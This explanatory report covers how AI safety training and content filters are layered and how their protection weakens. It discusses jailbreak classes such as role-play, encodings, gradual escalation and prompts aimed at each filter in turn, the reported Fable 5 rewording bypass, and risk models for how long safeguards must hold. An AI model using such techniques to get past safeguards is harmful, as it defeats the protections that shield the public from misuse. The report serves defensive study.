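# How deployed AI safety training and content filters weaken under downgrade and combined attacks

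## How deployed models are protected, and how that protection weakens

A large language model learns from a very large collection of text and picks up dangerous knowledge from it, such as how pathogens spread and how malicious software works. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Filters, also called classifiers, are separate and usually smaller models that check inputs or outputs and can block them. Developers also monitor use and limit access. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes the major laboratories as converging on this layered arrangement because training alone does not secure a model.

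Much of the protection can lie outside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (a system card is a developer's published safety report on a model) describes both as having the same model parameters. Anthropic adds extra biology and cybersecurity filters to Fable 5, which is for the general public, and lifts the relevant ones for vetted partners using Mythos 5.

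### The path of a request

On some chat services, a router first decides which of several models will answer a user's question. The Prompt Index's *GPT-5 System Card Unpacked* describes a router in OpenAI's GPT-5 that picks either a fast model for everyday questions or a slower reasoning model for harder ones. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, instead checks the input before routing it.

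The input filter scores the question, and the application around it determines what happens next. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an openly published input filter, returns a verdict and a score for each category of harm. Whoever runs the service sets the threshold and the response, so two services with the same filter may protect their users differently. The most common response is to block the request and return a fixed refusal. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test of filters in Southeast Asian languages, found that blocking made the answers safer but left many more requests without a useful reply. Adding a cautionary instruction before the model answers, or rewriting harmful output afterwards, worked better overall than blocking.

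A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* gives an example from the week of Fable 5's release in June 2026. The question "What is protein?" triggered the filter but got a normal answer shortly afterwards, presumably because Anthropic had adjusted the filter.

Filters in large services check more than the user's latest message. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks run on every request and also cover files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. Some filters also use signals from inside the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor released in September, describes a two-stage cybersecurity filter. A probe, a small detector that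 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text), screens all traffic. A separate language model then checks whatever the probe flags, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

If the virus question passes, the main model receives it, usually with a system prompt, which contains the service's standing instructions and comes before the conversation. The model's safety training then influences how it answers. In the usual method, human or AI raters judge the model's answers, and further training moves the model towards the answers they prefer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) calls safety training the first line of defence and considers it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. It also describes separate input and output filters as standard for the most capable models.

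An output filter then checks the answer, and can do so while the model is still writing. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic-language models, describes filters that classify each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears, which lets the system stop an answer before it is finished.

When a filter fires, some systems refuse the request and others use a fallback, in which the system itself switches to another model or mode. Fable 5.1 sends most blocked questions to an older Claude model. A system also needs a rule for when a filter cannot run. The system fails open if it lets the request through unfiltered, and fails closed if it refuses.

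The last layer is review after the conversation has ended. OpenAI's description of its GPT-4 safeguards mentioned reviewers who checked that the filters were blocking the right content and investigated unusual traffic for new kinds of abuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its GPT-6 Astra model, lists "offline detection and threat disruption" beside trained refusals and filters. Review can also change how the earlier layers behave, since Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts OpenAI assesses as higher risk.

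Filters can stop many attacks that safety training alone does not. Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks* (February 2025) reported an Anthropic experiment in which attacks succeeded 86% of the time against a Claude model without filters and 4.4% of the time with them. The filters raised refusals by less than one percentage point and required nearly 24% more computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a later version that refused 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no single attack drew answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. An attack that drew out only half of the answers would not have counted as a success.

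### The attacks

A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Kumari, in *Explained*, sorts the common kinds into role-play that recasts a forbidden request as fiction or professional work, disguised wording such as codes and translations, and conversations that move by small steps from harmless questions to a harmful one. A universal jailbreak is more serious because it works on most harmful requests in a category. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's testing for the British government, Davies (2025) compares it to a recipe. A jailbreak that works only once is of little use to someone whose long harmful project needs many accurate answers.

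A downgrade attack makes a system use an older, weaker or less protected option that it still supports. A combined attack uses several techniques together or targets several layers of protection at once. In an adaptive attack, the attacker adjusts to how the defence reacts, for example by revising a refused request and trying again.

Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that end in a confirmed harmful answer. The figure means little unless readers also know which attacks were used, how many attempts were allowed and who or what judged the answers. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, summarising the International AI Safety Report, puts success at about 50% for attackers who get ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a success rate of about 7% per attempt would produce that result (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52), so a developer could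 publish either 7% or 50% for the same system.

### Why safety training fails

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed the two explanations that most later work starts from. The first, which they call competing objectives, is that a model is trained to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing very unlikely text, so the model complies. The conflict is built into the training method. For example, the formula used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of GPT-4, scores the model on human preferences but also penalises it for drifting from the original model and for predicting ordinary text less well, and these other terms can outweigh safety.

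Their second explanation is mismatched generalization. The first stage of training, on general text, covers far more kinds of input than safety training does. A model can therefore understand a harmful request in a form that its safety training never included, and answer it instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues' clearest case was a simple text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand encoded requests, so the encoding didn't help an attacker. GPT-4's greater ability made it more vulnerable, because it could read the encoded requests and answered 34% of the harmful ones.

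The study tested 30 attack methods, most of them based on the two explanations, on 32 harmful requests. Three simple techniques succeeded against GPT-4 on 22%, 25% and 34% of the requests. Combining the three raised the success rate to 56%, and a longer combination reached 94%. On another 317 requests that were not used to design the attacks, the longer combination succeeded 93% of the time against GPT-4 and 87% against Anthropic's Claude v1.3. Claude's results also showed the limits of fixing one weakness at a time. It resisted every role-play attack, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but at least one other method worked for each of the 32 original requests.

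Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, whether or not it was accurate, which raises the success rates. They also had no access to the training data of the models they tested, so their evidence for the causes is indirect. The attacks that the theory predicts do work, and versions without the key element mostly fail. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis, and refines it by examining which domains of language each stage of training covers. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses combined attacks on a newer model to add support for mismatched generalization.

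Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, and later evidence supports this. Davies reports that in a public attack competition, more capable models were only slightly more resistant, with capability explaining about a tenth of the variation in resistance between models. Deliberate work on safeguards has helped much more. On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an improvement OpenAI credits to new training techniques. Safety training can therefore cover more cases than it did in 2023, though Astra still failed to refuse about one in twelve of those requests before production filters were applied.

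In the same paper, Wei and colleagues warn that a filter less capable than the model it guards may miss a threat that the model can interpret, such as a request in an encoding that only the model can read. They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model itself.

### Four ways in which protection falls

A model's parameters are the numbers set by training. While they stay fixed, the same input gives the same probabilities over possible answers, however long the model has been in service. Chance still affects which answer the model gives, which is one reason repeated attempts help an attacker. Protection weakens only when something around the parameters changes or someone replaces them. A safeguard's durability, meaning how long it keeps a stated level of protection, therefore depends on the whole situation and can't be determined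 from the model alone.

A deployed model's protection can weaken without any change to the model, as people discover weaknesses that were there at release. After Anthropic released Fable 5, Amazon found that rewording a security-testing request could get it past the restrictions. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the United States government then imposed export restrictions and that the model was unavailable for three weeks. Anthropic considered the bypass minor, and Techzine agreed, since less capable models could find the same software flaws.

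**The developer changes the model or the filter.** A new version can be worse in one respect even if it is better in most others. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-message harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models had. Filter changes can be even harder to notice, because the rules and thresholds are often in a configuration file that the operator can edit without retraining, as in the SAFESHIELD design.

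**Requests reach a weaker route.** Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and Anthropic largely addressed this by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its own chat site. Companies that use the same models through Anthropic's API write their own system prompts, so they presumably don't get the correction unless they add one. The same model can therefore be less safe through the API than on claude.ai.

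**Attackers target several layers together.** Help Net Security describes tests in which layered protections collapsed when attackers wrote prompts that targeted each filter in sequence. Layers help most when they fail on different inputs. If a prompt is disguised in a way that safety training doesn't cover and a small filter can't decode, it gets past both, and the second layer adds almost no protection against it.

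### A weaker safeguard, a stronger attacker or a stale test

A rise in the attack success rate does not show which of these things has happened, though people often report all of them as "the safeguard got weaker". The safeguard itself has weakened only when the same attacks, with the same number of tries and the same judge, succeed more often against the new version than against the old. Mythos 5.1's handling of single harmful messages weakened in this way, and the developer can fix it by retraining the model or restoring the earlier setting.

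When attackers have become stronger, rather than the protection weaker, new attacks succeed against an unaltered version of the model, while old attacks do no better than before. Attackers and defenders can also improve at the same time. Davies's team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak one model, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later. Davies says his team's methods grew more sophisticated each time defenders made progress. If the team was more skilled when it tested the second model, the difference in times understates how much the safeguards had improved. Even so, the team had jailbroken every model it tried.

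A test is stale when its score no longer tracks the protection that users get, which usually makes a safeguard look better than it is. Some tests become too easy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two older tests of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads) because recent models score near the top on them, and warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. A subtler problem comes from how testers collect attacks. Astra's fixed set of jailbreaks came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, so those earlier models were bound to score badly on it, as OpenAI points out. OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which guards against Astra having learned the test, but the comparison with older models still favours Astra. The same effect may explain part of the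 rise from 59% to 91.5% if OpenAI assembled that test set in a similar way.

Ratings of individual jailbreaks become outdated too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a scale that measures how much a jailbreak adds to what an attacker could already do with existing tools. As Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains, that baseline changes as models improve, so a rating of zero from 2026 will probably mean something else in 2028.

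## Deciding what must hold, against whom and for how long

A durability requirement specifies a category of harm, the attacker's skill, budget and available time, the level of protection, and how long that protection must last. Without these details, no test can disprove a developer's claim that a model's safeguards "should last". Suppose a developer states that for eight months after release, a person with $9,000 and no security training will need more than 25 days of work to get past the cybersecurity safeguards. If a tester who fits that description does it in ten days, the safeguards have failed.

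Some models need no such requirement. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe). A developer can argue from inability if the model couldn't cause the harm even with its safeguards off. Otherwise the argument has to rest on red teaming, in which people attack the safeguards on the developer's behalf to measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability. The paper acknowledges that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

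Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, propose one way to make that connection. They write a safety case for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. Their attacker is a "novice" with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. They cap the expected harm that the model adds at a threshold, T, which a developer could express in deaths or financial damage per year. For as long as the model is deployed, the developer has to keep showing that risk will stay below T for the next month.

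### From red-team effort to risk

An attack success rate doesn't translate directly into risk. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version of Anthropic's filters, uses an illustrative model in which a harmful project has many independent, equally difficult steps. If an attacker got usable help with one step in ten, they would get help with every step of a five-step project only once in 100,000 tries (0.1⁵). But a real attacker can retry a refused step, and a universal jailbreak works on every step. Clymer and colleagues instead measure how much time the safeguards add to the attacker's work.

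The developer asks experts to write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to know. Red teamers then try to get the answers from the protected model. They may reword or split the requests, start with the easiest, and use anything a novice could get, including other AI models and jailbreaks posted online. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The resulting curve for each red teamer shows how many requests the model had fulfilled after a given time.

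Some safeguards, such as account bans, are hard to include in such a test. If the developer banned red teamers whenever it caught them, they would spend much of their time opening new accounts. Instead, the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time needed to open a new account to their recorded time. A second red team estimates how long that takes by trying to get round the identity checks.

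The patching schedule also needs adjusting for the test. The hypothetical developer retrains the model and filters on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours, but a red teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish the whole set of requests before the next patch. The experts judged that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day, so during the test the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

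The developer combines the adjusted curves into an estimate of E(r), the time an attacker loses to the safeguards while getting r requests answered. What Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model then converts lost time into risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the expected number of attempts, D is the expected damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success across patient and impatient attackers. Experts estimate p(t) once for a world without the model and once for a world with the unprotected model. (The paper's printed formula for the first case contains the curve for the second, evidently by mistake.) The curve for the protected model follows from the red team's results:

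p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Q is the number of requests an attacker makes per day with the unprotected model. The equation shifts each point on the curve later by the time lost to safeguards. In an invented example, an attacker who makes 3 requests a day makes 120 in 40 days. If the safeguards add 50 days, the attacker reaches the same chance of success on day 90, and anyone who gives up on day 60 never reaches it. The same safeguards therefore prevent much more harm if most attackers give up early. The uplift is the risk with the protected model minus the risk without the model, and it has to stay below T.

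### When the developer has to act

The imaginary developer releases the model only if the estimated uplift is below the ceiling, T. The red team keeps working after release, because far more people are then attacking the model and may share what they find. Its members can spend months searching for jailbreaks, and they also look for ones posted on social media and black markets. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

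Clymer and colleagues test whether a one-month response is fast enough by simulating a sudden failure. Novices start their attempts at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak removes all protection. Risk then rises quickly and eventually settles at a higher level. With the example settings, it crosses the ceiling three months after the jailbreak appears, which leaves time for a one-month response.

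However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the developer's month begins when an evaluation shows the risk rising. If the jailbreak circulated for more than two months before the red team noticed it, the developer could use its full month and still be too late. A durability requirement should therefore limit the time to detection as well as the time to repair.

### The assumptions that carry the conclusion

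Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They say that some are false, though a developer can choose them so that they overstate the risk. The uplift model assumes that novices never succeed in under two weeks, and that a fixed number of attempts takes place each year, spread evenly and independent of one another. It also assumes that the AI model affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. Finally, it assumes that attackers send the protected model the same requests, in the same order, as they would send an unprotected one, and that they can use only a fixed number of answers a day.

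The two-week minimum matters most. If a few answers could cause serious harm within days, a one-month response would come too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast-moving harms as an open problem. The method therefore suits long projects better than, say, a single piece of malicious code.

The simulation also assumes that a new jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when, which is hard to defend. News of a working jailbreak could attract people who would never have tried without it, and risk would then cross the ceiling in less than three months. The safety case covers only novices following one route to harm. It relies on expert judgement that the model can't raise risk above the ceiling in any other way, so a model that greatly helped skilled groups would need a separate argument.

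Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also warn that too many cautious choices would produce false alarms and burden developers needlessly. The final risk figure is therefore weak evidence that a deployment is safe. The method is more useful for finding which quantity matters most, for instance whether halving the response time would lower risk more than doubling the time a jailbreak takes.

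### When an unprotected model can do the same

The main argument for giving a safeguard an end date, the substitution argument, also follows from the formula for uplift. The formula's baseline is a world without this model but with others. Once an unprotected model offers the same capability, an attacker can use that one instead, so even a perfect safeguard on the first model prevents very little. Anthropic reasoned similarly when it called the Fable 5 bypass minor because weaker models could find the same flaws, and the industry's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks has a similar baseline.

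Open-weight models are the most likely substitutes. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone can run and alter the models, and no one can recall them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that users can often remove the safety training and that the original developer can't impose filters or monitoring on private copies. The safeguards of the models the institute tested barely hindered its work.

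Estimates of when a substitute will arrive depend on what researchers measure. On general ability, the research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. It counted an open model as caught up once the closed one was no longer significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag rose to six months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and put the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind on 3 December. The leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

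The lag in cybersecurity has recently been somewhat longer. AISI found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was four months behind closed models on short tasks that test single skills and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network. AISI regards the second result as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of six to seven months for its successor, GLM-5.3.

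None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other capabilities. A general index isn't enough either, because an open model may match a closed one on average but remain well behind in the dangerous skill. In mid-2026, SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported a difference like this within cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 had beaten Anthropic's Claude Code at finding one common type of software flaw, but the co-founder of Semgrep, the company that ran the test, said no open-weight model came close to Anthropic's Mythos at turning flaws into working attacks.

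That judgement was soon out of date. By the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 had produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April.

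Lambert had earlier written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had been open-weight, because little had visibly changed a month after GLM-5.3's release. If he was right, the safeguards on Mythos had prevented less harm than many people feared. After a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October, he largely kept this view but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. The disclosures don't settle the dispute, since defenders also use these models to find flaws, and an attack takes more than a discovered flaw.

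A safeguard is still useful if an open model with the same capability arrives six months later. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capability without restrictions. By the time the open model arrives, developers have usually released stronger closed models, which need their own safeguards. The existence of a substitute can therefore be a reason to drop the requirement for one capability of one model, but not to relax the safeguards on that model's successor.

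A developer choosing how long a safeguard must hold should assume that open-weight models will be slow to catch up. If it plans for a lag of three months and the lag turns out to be seven, protection can lapse while its model is still the easiest source of help. Defenders should more cautiously assume a short lag, because they have to finish their repairs before it ends. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the lag may be too short, because open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and leading companies don't always release their best models. A sudden advance could also lengthen the lag. Closed models made a large jump in cyber ability in April 2026, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat it on the same schedule. The safest rule is to plan for the long end of the range and keep the safeguard at least until an open-weight model has matched the protected one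 on tests of the specific harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer plans a cybersecurity safeguard for a period of eight months, one month longer than the longest current cyber estimate. The other numbers in this example are invented. The attacker has $9,000 and spends $100 a day, which pays for 90 days. The harmful project needs 120 answers, which takes 40 days of working access at three answers a day. Each time the attacker breaks the safeguard, access lasts until the developer detects and repairs the break, and then the attacker must look for another.

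If detection and repair together take 30 days, one break provides only 30 of the 40 days the attacker needs, so the project requires two breaks. If each break takes b days, the whole project takes 2b + 40 days. This exceeds the 90-day budget only if b is more than 25, so the minimum time to break is 25 days. In general, this minimum is the attacker's spare time (here 90 − 40 = 50 days) divided by the number of breaks the project needs.

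| Time to detect and repair | Breaks needed | Each break must take more than | If the first jailbreak is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 4 | 12.5 days | about 17 days |
| 30 days | 2 | 25 days | 50 days |
| 45 days | 1 | 50 days | the requirement fails |

A developer that responds in 10 days can thus manage with a safeguard half as strong as the one a developer that responds in 30 days needs. The last column covers an attacker who gets the first jailbreak free from someone else. If the developer takes 45 days to respond, that attacker finishes the project before the repair, however strong the safeguard was.

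The calculation assumes that the attacker doesn't look for the next jailbreak while using the current one. Someone who did both at once would need less time, so a cautious developer would raise the minimum. The developer should also require that nearly all red teamers, for example 19 out of 20, need at least the minimum time, because many attackers could still finish sooner if only the average were 25 days.

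At six hours' work a day, 25 days is 150 hours. Davies's team of professional testers needed just over seven hours for the harder of the two models he compared. A novice working alone would probably take much longer, but one who finds a professional's jailbreak online needs almost no time. The developer should therefore plan for the last column.

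## How long older security mechanisms lasted

Few AI safeguards have been in use long enough to show how their protection weakens over time, but older security mechanisms have records going back decades. Some worked for years until a single discovery broke them, while others lost a little accuracy every month.

### Cryptographic algorithms

In 1977 the American government adopted DES, a cipher that scrambled messages with a 56-bit key, as a standard. An attacker could always find the key by trying all 2⁵⁶ possibilities (about 72 quadrillion), so the only obstacle was cost. That same year, the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine could find a key in about a day. Volunteers found one in 1997 by pooling thousands of ordinary computers. A year later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found one in under three days with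 a machine that cost less than $250,000. Both attacks worked by trying keys, which cheaper computing had made practical. The government withdrew the standard in 2005.

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which reduce a file of any length to a short fingerprint. A digital signature usually covers the fingerprint rather than the file. If an attacker can produce a harmless file and a malicious file with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the malicious one. Researchers found a partial weakness in MD5 in 1993, a year after its publication, and full collisions in 2004. Some companies that vouch for websites' identities kept signing with MD5, and in 2008 a research team used a collision to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. The spying program Flame, discovered in 2012, used another MD5 collision to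 pass as Microsoft software.

SHA-1 lasted longer. NIST, the American standards agency, dates its use from 1995. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) lists a theoretical collision attack in 2005, a warning from NIST against using SHA-1 in 2011, a ban on most uses in signatures in 2013 and a practical attack in 2017. Certificate authorities, the web's main users of the algorithm, stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017, according to SecurityWeek, shortly before the practical attack. NIST has given everyone else until the end of 2030 to stop using it. Even after that, NIST notes, some systems may need SHA-1 to handle information they used it to protect earlier.

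| Algorithm | Published | First known weakness | Practical break | Official end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1977 | 1977 (short key) | 1997 | 2005 |
| MD5 | 1992 | 1993 | 2004 | 2011, for signatures |
| SHA-1 | 1995 | 2005 | 2017 | 2030, planned |

The first known weakness in each algorithm came at least eleven years before the practical break, and the official end came at least seven years after it. The MD5 forgeries happened because people kept using an algorithm that researchers had already broken, so a longer warning would have helped only if users had acted on it.

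### Software flaws

Ordinary bug reports come fastest just after release and then slow down as developers fix the obvious faults. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, found that vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit, often take longer to start appearing. They examined 700 releases of 38 widely used programs and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability with the time from the first to the second. The first interval was longer in 62% of releases, compared with about half if reports had arrived at a constant rate, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54. The quiet period after release, which they call the honeymoon, had a median length of 110 days and ranged from one day to more than three years.

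They attribute the honeymoon to attackers' unfamiliarity with a new product. Their best evidence is that 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected earlier versions. Those flaws had survived at least one previous release, so they can't have been especially easy to find. When the first vulnerability was in code new to the release, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high, which fits the idea that attackers need time to learn new code. In about a fifth of cases there was no honeymoon, because the developer released the new version with a flaw that was already public.

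A program probably attracts more attackers as it gains users after release, which is another possible explanation. Clark and colleagues didn't measure how many people were searching, but they suggest that a first discovery may also draw other attackers to the same product. Under any of these explanations, a few months without a reported break is weak evidence that a new product is secure.

Over longer periods, persistent repair can make software safer. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) examined 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. The study used the code's history to find when each flaw was introduced and when it was fixed. Eighty-seven were already present in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical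 model estimated the rate at about one report every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end.

The improvement was slow. Half of the old flaws that were eventually reported had lasted more than two and a half years, and Ozment and Schechter used the model to estimate that about a third of the old flaws were still undiscovered at the end. Old code also remained important, since at least 61% of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first. Ozment and Schechter had no record of how hard people were looking for flaws, so a loss of interest could account for some of the decline. They also counted groups of related flaws as one, which they acknowledge may make the system look better than it was.

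Other research disagreed about whether such improvement is normal. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that flaws are discovered at a constant rate over long periods. Ozment and Schechter point out that his database didn't reliably record when flaws had entered the code, and that he found no clear decline in the rate for three of the four systems he studied. They had chosen OpenBSD partly because its developers were so careful that it should show a decline if any system did. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, apparently because developers repaired old code, and not necessarily because they now write more secure code. Replacing most of a product could therefore undo much of the improvement.

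### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Public reports leave out flaws that someone has found and kept quiet. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the RAND research institute, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group that had developed them between 2002 and 2016. For 127 of these, they could estimate the time between the group finding the flaw and someone disclosing it publicly. The average was 6.9 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years.

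Many of the flaws were still secret when the study ended, so Ablon and Bogart had to extend the survival curve with a model. They chose one with a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that something still unbroken is broken. In that model the proportion of flaws still secret after t years is

S(t) = e^(−t/6.9)

Under this model, a flaw has roughly a 13% chance of becoming public in any year, however long it has already survived. The predicted median life is 4.8 years, close to the 5.07 years calculated directly from the records. The constant rate is only an approximation, because the actual flaws became public somewhat faster at first.

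Ablon and Bogart also give a much lower, often quoted figure of about 5.7%, the median share of the group's stockpile that outsiders discovered and disclosed in one year. The stockpile included flaws that developers had accidentally removed while revising code and flaws whose status was uncertain. The same records yield a 40% disclosure rate if all 14 years count as one period. Anyone who borrows a decay rate from another field therefore needs to know what period it covers and what the researchers included.

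The records come from one group of highly skilled specialists and may not be typical. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that public disclosure is only a proxy for the danger that most concerns critics of secrecy, that a hostile government will find the same flaw and also keep it secret. A flaw can therefore be dangerous long before it counts as dead. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, such as the type of flaw or the system it affected, that reliably predicted a long or short life, but so few flaws in the data had died that they could have missed a real difference.

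An average life of 6.9 years for one flaw is compatible with a median honeymoon of 110 days for a whole product, because a product usually contains many flaws. If a product has 20 independent flaws, each with the hazard rate in the RAND model, the expected time until the first becomes public is 6.9 years divided by 20, or about four months. Likewise, one jailbreak might stay unknown for years even though a different one breaks the same model within weeks.

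### Malware and spam detectors

A malware detector that learns from examples loses accuracy because new malware stops resembling those examples, not because an attacker finds a single flaw. Researchers missed much of this decline for years because of how they tested. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined three Android malware detectors on 129,000 apps that spanned more than three years. Published scores had reached 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

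Pendlebury and colleagues trace the inflated scores to two faults. Many tests mixed apps from different years at random, so a detector could learn from malware that appeared after the apps in its test, which is impossible in real use. The second fault is taking the malicious apps from one period and the harmless ones from another, because the detector can then learn to tell them apart by age. They propose training only on apps older than every app in the test, and drawing the harmless and malicious test apps from the same period.

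The other fault is testing with an unrealistic proportion of malware. A hypothetical detector catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 2% of harmless apps. If half the apps in the test are malicious, 98% of its alarms are correct. If one app in ten is malicious, the figure drops to 83%, and at one in a hundred it is 31%, even though the detector is equally good in all three cases. A test of an AI filter can mislead in the same way if it contains a larger share of harmful requests than ordinary traffic, where they are rare.

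To compare detectors that decline at different speeds, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced a measure called area under time, or AUT. A tester trains the detector once, then scores it in each of N later periods, such as months. If f(k) is the score in period k, then

AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summing from k = 1 to N − 1

Each term averages two neighbouring scores, so the result is the average height of the curve. A detector with perfect scores throughout gets 1. Suppose one detector scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 in four successive quarters. The three averages are 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55, which gives an AUT of 0.7. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 also gets 0.7, although its score held steady and then dropped suddenly. AUT is useful for choosing between detectors, but an operator who has to decide when to retrain needs to see the curve as well.

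Retraining helps, but *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the study, found that detectors may still perform inconsistently over time afterward. It also recommends choosing a test period that matches the decision at hand, such as the next three months. A three-year average would be of little use to someone who retrains every quarter.

Spam filters face opponents who deliberately cause the drift. In 2005, Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek tested what happened when spammers padded messages with words typical of legitimate email. Spammers with no information from the filter could get half of the previously blocked spam through by adding 150 words. If they could send test messages and see which ones the filter blocked, they needed only 30 words. A filter can therefore wear out faster when attackers can see its decisions. AI services usually can't hide their filters' decisions, because a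 user can see when the service refuses a request. A later section covers the evidence on drift in jailbreak detectors.

### CAPTCHAs and game copy protection

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle, originally a line of distorted letters, that a website uses to tell people from programs. By 2010 spammers could pay people about $1 to solve a thousand of them, so CAPTCHAs no longer stopped anyone to whom an account was worth more than a tenth of a cent. In 2014 Google reported that its own software read even the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Making the letters harder to read would have shut out people before it shut out programs, and Google began to rely more on how visitors behaved on the page.

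Copy protection for games has unusually precise records, because both the release date and the date of the first crack are public. Many publishers have used a system called Denuvo since 2014. Slashdot's *Denuvo's DRM Now Being Cracked Within Hours of Release*, which relays an October 2017 report by Ars Technica, lists two games that were cracked on the day of release and two more that were cracked within a day. Other Denuvo games went uncracked for months.

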